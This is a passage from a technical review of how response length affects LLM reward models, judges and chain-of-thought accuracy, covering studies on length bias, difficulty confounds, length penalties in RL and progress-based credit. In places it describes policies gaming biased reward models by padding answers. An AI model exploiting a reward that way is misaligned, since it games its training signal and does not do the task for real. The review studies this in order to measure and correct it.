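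They also trained a policy on the bias-only expert's reward alone. Its answers were about as long as those from ordinary PPO (averaging 684 against 689), but a separate reward model based on GPT-J gave them an average score of 0.148, compared with 0.241 for ordinary PPO and 0.191 for the starting model. Ordinary PPO's policy had apparently learned something useful besides length. This contrasts with the experiments in which a length formula did as well as a learned reward, perhaps because the bias-only expert was given noisy text and could have rewarded bad habits that a pure length formula would not.

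The product of experts reduced the reward's dependence on length but did not remove it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. On Anthropic's evaluation data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for Llama, and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca.

Later researchers support the aim of both methods but doubt that a low correlation with length is enough. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define a reward free of length bias as one that would not change if an answer's length changed while everything not caused by length stayed the same. Such a reward must be statistically independent of length, but independence alone does not satisfy the definition. For example, a reward model might score longer answers higher on programming questions and lower on greetings. The two tendencies may cancel out across all prompts, yet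 a policy could still get a higher reward by padding its programs. The length correction that Fein and colleagues tested on newer reward models failed in a similar way.

Testing the definition directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length. Wang and colleagues note that these are very hard to produce, because it isn't clear what the 50-word version of a 100-word answer would be. They settle for making scores independent of length, which they enforce by sorting answers into length bins and penalising differences between the bins' score distributions.

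They also tried applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which better handles the problem of useful length. If preferred answers are longer because they contain more, the reward can still score them higher as a group, as long as it doesn't track length within either group. But if people preferred some answers merely for their length, that bias can stay in the reward too.

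### A correlation that misleads

Researchers often start with a simpler measurement, the raw correlation between length and score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found a strong correlation, but it turned out to be poor evidence of whether judges reward length. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers against a rubric containing the official answer and any scoring criteria the examiners had published.

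Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. At high effort, Luna outscored Claude by 0.055 with fewer than half as many characters.

Lin attributes the reversal to completeness. On a given question, an answer that meets more of the criteria is usually longer and deserves a higher score. Using more words to make the same points earns no extra credit.

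An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. A terse writer answers a question three times, in 100, 200 and 300 characters, and meets one, two and three criteria. A wordy writer uses 400, 500 and 600 characters and also meets one, two and three. Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is about 0.48, although both writers average two criteria and neither would gain by padding. If each of the wordy writer's answers scored slightly higher than the terse writer's matching answer, the correlation would rise to 0.71, because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference.

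The same caution applies to the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured for their reward models. On their own, these figures could reflect a bias towards length or longer answers being more complete. The case for bias in those models rests on other evidence, especially their poor accuracy and their tendency to score the longer answer higher even when people had rejected it.

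However, Lin's comparison between writers doesn't prove that the judges ignored length. The two groups of answers came from different models, which may also have differed in skill. If Claude's answers contained slightly less of what the examiners wanted but the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages could still have come out equal.

A blank answer sheet may also have inflated the within-question correlation. Lin had the judges grade one, and it always scored zero. If six answers of different lengths all got the same score, adding a blank would give a rank correlation of 0.61 between length and score. Lin excludes the blank sheet from the statistics on agreement between judges but doesn't say whether it is also excluded from the length correlation.

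The results for Luna alone are easier to interpret because its answers stayed near 230 characters as its reasoning effort rose, while its average score went from 0.790 to 0.934. Better answers scored higher at nearly equal length, with no statistical adjustment. Human graders didn't check the scores, but the judges gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so they had a standard to apply.

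That standard may explain the apparent lack of length bias. On half of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and then the official answer as well. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 is perfect agreement, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. AlpacaEval's judge and ordinary reward models are not given an official answer, so a finding about judges with a rubric may not apply to them.

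### Changing the length of a model's own answers

Prompting the same model to write at different lengths separates the effect of length from differences between models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Med Evidence Bench, which uses this approach to adjust its scores. Models interpret clinical cases and laboratory reports in Chinese. A language model checks each response against criteria that doctors wrote for the case, so a longer response has more chances to meet them.

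To measure the effect, they prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed responses to 406 cases. DeepSeek's median response grew from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose with length for both models. The average slope was 0.058 per 1,000 characters. They then adjusted each response from all ten models in the benchmark:

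adjusted score = max[0, S − β(L − L₀)]

Here S is the original score, L is the length in characters, β is the slope per character, and L₀ is the median length for that type of case. A response 1,000 characters longer than the median loses up to 0.058 points, and one that much shorter gains the same amount. A response with a safety-critical error scores zero whatever its length.

Adjusting the scores didn't change the ranking of the ten models on cases built from real laboratory reports. On simpler cases with an explicit question, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted scores was 0.93. There, Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456 and took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which fell from 0.453 to 0.407.

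The prompts produced real variation in length, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommended, but they also changed the content. A model asked for a detailed interpretation will probably mention more findings and recommendations, which earn points under the criteria. Much of the slope may therefore reflect useful content, in which case the adjustment removes points that the longer responses had earned.

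The correction is also rough for individual models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues estimated the slope from two models and applied it to all ten. Even between those two, it ranged from 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters on the simpler cases. They present the adjusted scores as a check on whether their conclusions depend on how length is treated (a sensitivity analysis), and they don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

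Used this way, the length adjustment doesn't require deciding whether length is a bias or a sign of more content. OpenEvidence, a medical system, came first on the laboratory reports with or without the adjustment. On the simpler cases, though, the choice between Doubao and Kimi depends on whether length is treated as a bias, and on whether a doctor would want to read the extra text.

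## Does changing the length of reasoning change its accuracy?

A program that checks final answers ignores length, so studies of chains of thought don't have to correct for a biased judge. Right responses are usually shorter than wrong ones, but that alone doesn't show that changing the length changes accuracy. The table gives average lengths in tokens from Fatemi and colleagues. The first two models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, and the other two write much shorter solutions. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

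| Model | MATH, right | MATH, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | MMLU-STEM, right | MMLU-STEM, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 | 1,577 | 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 | 818 | 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 | 382 | 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 | 383 | 406 |

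Wrong responses are longer on average than correct ones in all twelve comparisons. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this challenges the belief that high accuracy requires very long reasoning. But the averages mix problems of very different difficulty, and a hard problem can make a response both longer and more likely to be wrong.

### Difficulty can reverse the comparison

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones. It usually reasons longer on the hard ones.

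| | Short attempts | Long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 810 of 900 right (90%) | 95 of 100 right (95%) |
| Hard problems | 10 of 100 right (10%) | 270 of 900 right (30%) |
| All problems | 820 of 1,000 right (82%) | 365 of 1,000 right (36.5%) |

Long attempts are more accurate on both kinds of problem, by 5 percentage points on the easy ones and 20 on the hard ones. But when the two kinds are combined, short attempts are right 82% of the time and long ones only 36.5%, because most of the short attempts were at easy problems. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If a short attempt takes 1,000 tokens and a long one 10,000, right answers average about 3,800 tokens and wrong ones about 8,000. That is close to the two-to-one ratio of wrong to right answer lengths for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on the AIME, even though longer reasoning improves accuracy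 on both kinds of problem in this example.

Real models also write longer responses and make more mistakes when problems are harder. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle, each at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average response grew from about 4,150 tokens to 19,860, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Because the puzzles also got harder, these results are not evidence that longer reasoning made GPT-5 less accurate.

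Harder problems lengthen responses even when a model gets them right. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten responses per question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. They looked at the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times. Its responses averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that R1-Distill also always got right, and 2,833 tokens on the harder ones, which R1-Distill sometimes got wrong.

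Token limits also distort the comparison, because a response cut off at the limit counts as both long and wrong. Su and colleagues set a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and both models' wrong responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many of them probably hit the limit.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Su and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank. Every rank covers the same questions, so difficulty is held fixed. R1-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Both models were less accurate with their longest responses.

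The token limit may explain part of that decline, but probably not all. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excludes unfinished responses and still finds that shorter thinking is preferable for a given question, even though harder questions need more thinking. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy on the 2024 AIME rises with length, peaks and then falls for both Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Length there is relative to other responses to the same problem, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest.

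Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. They collected 16 responses per question from ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 difficult science questions. For each response i to question q, they subtracted the question's average from both length and correctness, then calculated

correlation(Lᵢ − L̄_q, cᵢ − c̄_q)

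where L is the length and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A hard question's long responses no longer count as long unless they exceed that question's own average. For most models the correlation was negative, so shorter responses were more often right. The result was most consistent on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones it was mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer responses.

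Length seems to matter mostly on questions that a model can solve only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. On questions that a model got right in 25% to 75% of attempts, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its correct responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Part of the peak could come from measuring length in standard deviations from the average length of the correct responses to each question. If a question has only two correct responses, neither can be more than one standard deviation from their average, so any response further away must be wrong.

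Studies of this kind control for difficulty, but not for whether an attempt started badly. As with self-reflection, an attempt may run long because it was already going wrong, in which case cutting it short wouldn't improve accuracy.

Feng and colleagues had another model divide each chain of thought into steps and mark steps as failed if they were in branches that the chain later abandoned. Across all ten models, the share of failed steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did. Failed branches also seem to lower accuracy themselves. When the researchers removed them from chains that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. This edit shortened the chains but also removed misleading content, so the gain doesn't show that length itself was the problem.

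Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also held the approach fixed. They paired a short and a long response by the same model to the same question, with the long one at least 1.5 times the length of the short one. They kept only pairs that a judge model classified as following the same reasoning plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but within these pairs the relationship almost disappeared.

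The experiment covered 25 models. Among 13 reasoning models developed independently of DeepSeek's distilled ones, the longer response on MATH was 0.5 percentage points less accurate (95% interval, 0.0 to 1.0 points less). For the distilled DeepSeek models, it was 1.9 points more accurate. A second judge's results went in the same direction for both groups, with a loss of 0.7 points for the first and a gain of 3.2 for the second. For models without special reasoning training, the two judges disagreed on whether the longer response was more or less accurate.

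The researchers also had a model label the purpose of the extra tokens in the longer responses, without telling it which responses were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer response won than when it lost. Checking was more common in wins, for both the distilled DeepSeek models and the independent ones. This fits the second view's claim that checks can improve accuracy, but it also means that token count is a poor measure of useful reasoning.

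Because the comparison pairs only responses that follow the same plan, it also misses any benefit that comes from the model using longer reasoning to abandon a bad method and find a better one.

### Making a fixed model think longer

Researchers can also change the length directly by giving a model a larger token budget or telling it to continue reasoning. The weights stay the same, so any change in accuracy can't be due to a difference in skill between checkpoints.

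*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tests 14 models on questions that depend on factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6% on a set of short factual questions when their budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024, but the smaller budget had often cut their reasoning off. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so these results may not apply to mathematics.

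*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports on reasoning models prompted to "Wait & think" when they would have stopped. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The paper attributes much of the early gain to answers becoming more varied, which it explains with a simple model. Imagine that possible answers lie on a line. The policy's answers have a normal distribution with spread σ, centred at a distance d from the correct answer, and the reward falls off around the correct answer with width s. The expected reward is then proportional to

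(σ² + s²)^(−1/2) × exp[−d² / (2(σ² + s²))]

The expected reward is highest when σ² + s² equals d². If the policy's typical answer is wrong, some extra spread helps because a few attempts land near the right one, but too much spread makes such attempts rarer. If the typical answer is already right, d is zero and any extra spread lowers the expected reward. Real answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a line, but the model shows how longer thinking could raise accuracy for a while without improving the reasoning.

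The experiments covered only mid-sized models. Forced continuation also makes a model carry on past the point where it would have stopped, which its training may not have prepared it to do. A policy that learned to write longer responses through reinforcement learning may use the extra length better.

Wang and Reid had a similar problem when they gave models rewritten reasoning. They rewrote a model's chain of thought into a concise and a verbose version with the same calculations. The model then had to finish from each version, with the numbers masked so that it couldn't copy the answer. In a pilot test, none of 335 verbose rewrites began with a token that the model's own sampling would have allowed, so the text was clearly unlike its normal output.

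The verbose versions still tended to help, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points, although many of the individual differences could have been due to chance. When the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, the advantage roughly tripled on four arithmetic benchmarks. Filler text of the same length gave no advantage, which suggests that extra passes through the network were not enough on their own.

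### Training policies to reason at different lengths

These experiments all leave training unchanged, but Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied it. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, they trained many policies that differed mainly in how strongly the training discouraged length.

They used three small models: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The basic algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides the loss by the total number of tokens in a group of responses. For a given model and task, every policy trained on the same dataset for the same number of steps, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. The method that all three models shared, called ALP, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

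R(x, y) = 1[y is correct] − β × len(y) × max(acc(x), 1/G)

Here acc(x) is the share of the G = 16 responses to problem x that were correct. The penalty for an extra token is eight times as large on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time, so the policy can reason longer on hard problems. Setting β to zero gives ordinary DAPO. The researchers trained a new policy for each value of β, which produced a range of average lengths.

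They also tried two other methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One penalises correct responses that are long compared with other correct responses to the same problem, and the other gives shorter correct responses more weight in the update. On four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy under all three methods rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. ALP showed the same pattern on two programming benchmarks.

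The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best ALP policy scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy peaked less sharply across the ALP runs, and the policy without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best of them.

On the 2025 AIME, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder, so even the policies with the longest responses hadn't reached the point where extra length hurts. That is plausible, but each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points on the 2024 test is about one and a half problems. Sampling 64 responses to each problem gives a precise average for those 30, but another 30 could have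 a different optimal length, as the 2025 test did.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for the curve on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The first was that policies with short responses did worse because they process fewer tokens per step and so had less to learn from. The curve kept its shape when every policy trained for the same 576 GPU-hours, which gave the short ones more steps. The second was that long responses failed because they hit the 32,000-token limit in testing. Doubling the limit to 64,000 didn't remove the decline. Most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, so responses that never finish could still account for some of the lost accuracy.

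The Qwen3-4B-Base result on the 2024 AIME is hard to explain under the second view. The policy trained without a length penalty earned reward only for correct answers, yet its responses ended up longer and less accurate than those of the policy trained with one. If responses had grown only because longer ones were right more often, the extra length should have raised accuracy. Division by each response's length, which Dr. GRPO removes, can't explain the growth either, because DAPO doesn't use it. Perhaps the longer reasoning did help on the training problems, which were not from the AIME. The log-linear trend that Zhang and colleagues found on programming problems may also extend further for larger models with higher limits.

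### Why the most common answer keeps improving

A fall in accuracy can happen in two ways. The policy may settle on wrong answers more often, or it may still favour the right answer while its individual attempts scatter. To distinguish them, Nohara and colleagues grouped the responses to each problem by final answer, or by what a program outputs on test inputs. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that fall outside it:

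mode leakage = average over problems of (1 − share of responses in the largest group)

Two invented policies, each making ten attempts at two problems, show how these measures can diverge from ordinary accuracy.

| | Shorter policy | Longer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers |
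| Accuracy of single attempts | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The longer policy is less reliable on any one attempt, but a majority vote would now get both problems right.

Nohara and colleagues found that in most of their comparisons, mode accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell, and mode leakage rose among the policies with the longest responses. In several settings, leakage was also high for the policies with the shortest responses, but there the mode was often wrong because the policy hadn't settled on any answer. Leakage was lowest at the lengths where single attempts were most accurate. The centre of the answers moved towards the right answer while their spread grew, whereas in the simple model of forced thinking only the spread changes.

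These measurements describe the scatter but don't explain it. One possible cause is that a long chain has more steps where an error can occur. Successful attempts all reach the same answer, while errors at different steps lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can remain the most common even as more attempts fail. Unfinished responses could also contribute, since they have no final answer to match the most common one.

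The shorter policy may therefore be better for someone who takes a single answer, and the longer one for someone who can generate many answers and vote among them. *Does Thinking More always Help?* recommends this kind of voting over a single extended attempt, because voting divides the same token budget among several separate lines of reasoning.

### A length penalty changes more than length

In this experiment, the length penalty can change which problems a policy learns from as well as how long its responses are. Under ordinary GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a problem that all 16 responses solve. With a length penalty, the shorter responses can get positive advantages and the longer ones negative advantages, so easy problems can affect the update. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training with a given penalty, and the change in response length is only one possible cause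 of that effect.

Trying to control length can also backfire. Nohara et al. tested a method that trains only on the eight shortest of 16 responses, and responses got longer. They suspect that discarding long wrong responses removed the training signal that discourages them. He et al. rewarded Qwen3-4B for brevity and saw responses shrink and then lengthen again, mostly because wrong responses got longer. When they rewarded length instead, responses got longer, but the later growth coincided with more cyclic repetition.

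Some training settings can also change length and accuracy together. In early runs on another small model, Nohara and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time and updated the policy on batches of 32. Response length and test scores both declined. When they generated and updated on the same 64 prompts, length rose steadily and scores stayed stable. They traced the problem to instability caused by updating the policy several times on old responses. Someone who saw only the runs with declining scores might have blamed the decline on shorter reasoning.

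### Length-matched baselines in training papers

When a new training method raises accuracy and also lengthens responses, a length-matched baseline would show how much of the accuracy gain remains when length is held equal. The baseline is a policy trained with the old method whose responses are about as long as the new policy's.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, acknowledge that they lack one. Their method, MCPO, changes how GRPO distributes a response's advantage among its tokens. Tokens where the policy nearly chose something else get more of the credit when a response succeeds and less of the blame when it fails. Across five training runs of a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.95% with MCPO, compared with 29.4% with GRPO, and average length was 3,275 tokens,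 compared with 1,208.

The two largest gains, of 9.5 and 7.6 percentage points, came in the runs where GRPO's responses were shortest, at 652 and 831 tokens. Across all ten GRPO and MCPO runs of this model, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.87. MCPO may have helped mainly by preventing overly short answers, and the researchers say that their experiments can't separate this effect from better credit assignment. The gains were concentrated on problems that GRPO solved some of the time, where He and colleagues also found that length matters. But almost any improvement would show up there, because a policy can't improve on problems it always solves, and those it never solves may be too hard for it.

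In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), response lengths on MATH questions stayed between 433 and 557 tokens across all reinforcement learning runs, compared with 466 for the base model, so a large increase in length can't explain any improvement there. On open-ended questions, runs trained with a reward model produced longer responses when their training prompts were more open-ended. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the runs trained on such prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points but didn't change the methods' ranking.

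For MCPO, the missing baseline could be produced by training GRPO for longer or by adding a reward for length. With a length reward, however, the policy might reach 3,275 tokens by repeating itself. It would then match MCPO's token count but not its amount of reasoning, and MCPO would look better than it should.

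## Which parts of a response earn the reward?

Two responses of equal length can contain very different amounts of useful reasoning, so comparing responses of the same length doesn't show which parts earned the reward. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens doesn't either. A correct 4,000-token response with a reward of 1 averages 0.25 per thousand tokens, whether those tokens contain the key step or repeat the question. The ratio also favours guessing. A 20-token guess that is right 20% of the time earns an average of 0.01 per token, 40 times as much as a 4,000-token response that is always right.

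Reward per token has no fixed meaning when the reward comes from a reward model, because only differences between scores matter. A 100-token answer that scores −2 gets −0.02 per token. Padding it to 200 tokens without changing the score raises the ratio to −0.01. Adding 5 points to every score changes no preference, but the same padding then lowers the ratio from 0.03 to 0.015.

A better method is to score the response at successive points and credit each segment with the change. If v₀ is the score before the first segment and vⱼ the score after segment j, then

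credit for segment j = vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁

The credits add up to the total gain, and a segment that doesn't change the score gets zero credit, however long it is. How to interpret the credits depends on which score is used.

### Why expected success can't show average progress

For a verifiable reward, an obvious score for a partial response is the probability that the policy will answer correctly if it continues from there. Researchers estimate this probability by sampling several continuations and taking the fraction that are correct. They also train process reward models, which score partial solutions, to predict it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far.

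Averaged over the policy's responses, this score never changes. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, write it as

Φₜ = E[Y | Fₜ]

where Y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and Fₜ is everything written up to step t. It follows that

E[Φₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Φₜ

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The expected change is zero because Φₜ already averages over everything the policy might write next. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem. In half of its continuations, it finds a good substitution in the next paragraph and the chance rises to 80%. In the other half, it tries a wrong approach and the chance falls to 20%. The average is still 50%, so the average credit is zero. If the next paragraph were padding, the chance would stay at 50% in every continuation, and the average credit would also be zero.

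The size of the changes does distinguish the two paragraphs. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses the fact that if the initial chance of success is p, the squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average. For p = 0.5 the total is 0.25, of which the paragraph with the substitution contributes 0.09 and the padding none. *BRIAR* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning by sampling further continuations only from points where the outcome is still open. Squared changes can locate the text where success or failure was decided, but they don't show whether the reasoning made success more likely.

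Looking only at correct responses doesn't solve the problem. Their success probability ends at 100%, so their credits must add up to a gain. If a policy chose between two answers at random, its correct responses would show a gain of 50 percentage points at that choice.

The same property matters in training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Rewarding Progress* that adding a reward for each step, equal to the change in the policy's own expected success, gives the same update as rewarding the final answer alone. They instead measure the change with a different policy, called the prover, which must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover solves the problem from almost any point and a very weak one fails from almost any point, so in both cases useful steps and restatements of the question get about zero reward.

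Setlur and colleagues found that, with suitable provers, reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples and reached over 6% higher accuracy than with a reward for the outcome alone. They also argue that a step shouldn't earn credit for looking correct or relevant, because a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach the answer.

### Measuring progress with forced answers

Forced-answer accuracy measures how often the policy would be right if it had to answer now. It can rise on average because it doesn't forecast what the policy will do later. The table gives invented readings for a large set of responses that all run to 4,000 tokens. The last column shows the average expected success if the policy continues.

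| Tokens of reasoning | Forced-answer accuracy | Progress since previous reading | Expected final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 71% |
| 1,000 | 25% | +5 points | 71% |
| 2,000 | 70% | +45 points | 71% |
| 3,000 | 72% | +2 points | 71% |
| 4,000 | 71% | −1 point | 71% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 51 points, 50 of them in the first half (2,000 tokens) and one in the second. Dividing the final accuracy by the token count would have given all four segments equal credit, including for the 20% accuracy the policy already had without reasoning. Expected final success is 71% in every row, so it gives no credit to any segment.

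The two scores are still useful together. Zhou and colleagues prove that expected final success minus current forced-answer accuracy equals the average remaining progress. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If forced to answer now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the first should stop and the second should continue.

Accuracy at different lengths has to be measured on the same responses. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so accuracy among those still running can fall even if no answer gets worse. Zhou and colleagues tracked accuracy within the same chains, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 367 of the harder MATH-500 problems. The model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer,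 while the original continued.

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points, even though answers from the same chains improved by 8.5 points over successive intervals. The average fell because the chains that finished and dropped out of it were disproportionately correct, which lowered it by 16.8 points. With a seven-billion-parameter model, answers from the same chains improved by 20.0 points. All eleven configurations, which covered six models, showed some improvement within the same chains, although the uncertainty interval included zero with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Late reasoning therefore still helped on the problems that needed it.

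Much of the reasoning came after the model had reached its best answer. On a smaller set of chains, Zhou and colleagues calculated that if someone who knew the correct answers had stopped each chain where its answer was best, token use would have fallen by 39%. Accuracy would have risen by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. A policy can't drop those tokens in the same way, because doing so requires the correct answers. None of the 44 practical stopping rules they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

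### Training a policy to make progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, made progress part of the reward. They split a chain of thought into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which interrupt a line of reasoning. To measure accuracy after an episode, they told the model that its time was up and had it answer. The progress made by episode zⱼ, after earlier text c, is

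progress(zⱼ; c) = J(μ | c, zⱼ) − J(μ | c)

where μ is the policy that has to answer at once and J is its accuracy. Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds this as a bonus to the reward for a correct final answer.

The bonus stands in for a quantity they can't optimise directly, cumulative regret. This is the total shortfall in accuracy over a response of k episodes, compared with the best policy that could use the same number of episodes:

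regret = E[Σⱼ (J(best policy with j episodes) − J(μ after j episodes))]

Nobody knows the best policy, so the evaluation used perfect accuracy throughout as the baseline. Regret is then the area between the accuracy curve and 100%.

In the worked example, the shortfalls after each thousand tokens are 75, 30, 28 and 29 points, which add up to 162. For a policy that climbed evenly from 20% to 71% (through 33%, 46% and 58%), they would add up to 192. Both policies gain 51 points, but the first gains most of them sooner and so has less regret.

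Because the credits always add up to the same total, a bonus for the whole response's progress wouldn't favour the faster policy. MRT instead compares different ways of continuing from the same text. In the reinforcement learning version, the policy writes a random number of episodes and then produces a group of continuations, half of which answer immediately while the rest continue reasoning. If both halves are right equally often, the comparison favours neither on correctness alone, so padding earns neither a bonus nor a penalty.

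The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Both could already write long chains of thought.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO-style training with a length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 44.9% | 46.0% | – | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe MRT's gains as two to three times those of GRPO, but the two methods differ by only 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points. The length penalty did much worse, which suggests it removed useful reasoning along with the padding.

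The token savings were larger. Qu and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem, took a majority vote and counted all the tokens. The MRT policy needed about a fifth of the tokens on the 2024 AIME, and a quarter on MATH-500, to match the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen before training. It was 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO. These counts cover all the responses in a vote, so individual responses did not necessarily become five times shorter.

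After an initial rise, response length hovered around 5,000 tokens under both GRPO and MRT, and MRT's responses were usually slightly shorter. In DeepScaleR's earlier training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose while length fell, and both rose once the limit was 16,000. Accuracy can therefore improve without responses getting longer, at least in a model whose responses are already long. A model that starts with short solutions may have less to cut and may benefit more from extra reasoning.

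Qu and colleagues also looked for wasted reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In chains with 6 to 10 episodes, forced-answer accuracy rose with each episode, but in chains with 41 to 45, it didn't rise consistently and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and voting among several immediate answers often did better than continuing. Grouping chains by their total number of episodes prevents finished chains from distorting the curve but introduces another bias. The model would probably have stopped if it had found a convincing answer after ten episodes, so the longest group consists largely of chains in which it got stuck.

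### Checks that rarely change the answer

A verification step can be worth the extra tokens even if it leaves most answers unchanged. Suppose 90 out of 100 chains have the right answer after 2,000 tokens, and each then uses 500 more to check it. The check corrects five of the ten wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong. The other 94 answers stay the same, but accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. Someone who read only one chain would probably see an unchanged answer and call the check padding.

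Whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up to save them. Zhou and colleagues define the value of continuing as the expected gain in accuracy minus λ times the expected resources used, where λ is the accuracy worth giving up to save one unit. If a developer would give up one point of accuracy to save 200 tokens, a 500-token check that adds four points is worthwhile, because its tokens are worth only 2.5 points.

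Measuring progress can also credit the wrong segment. A model may find a mistake while checking its work but not correct it, so the forced answer remains wrong until a later attempt succeeds. If the two segments are credited separately, the check appears useless and the later attempt gets all the credit. Measuring their progress together avoids this.

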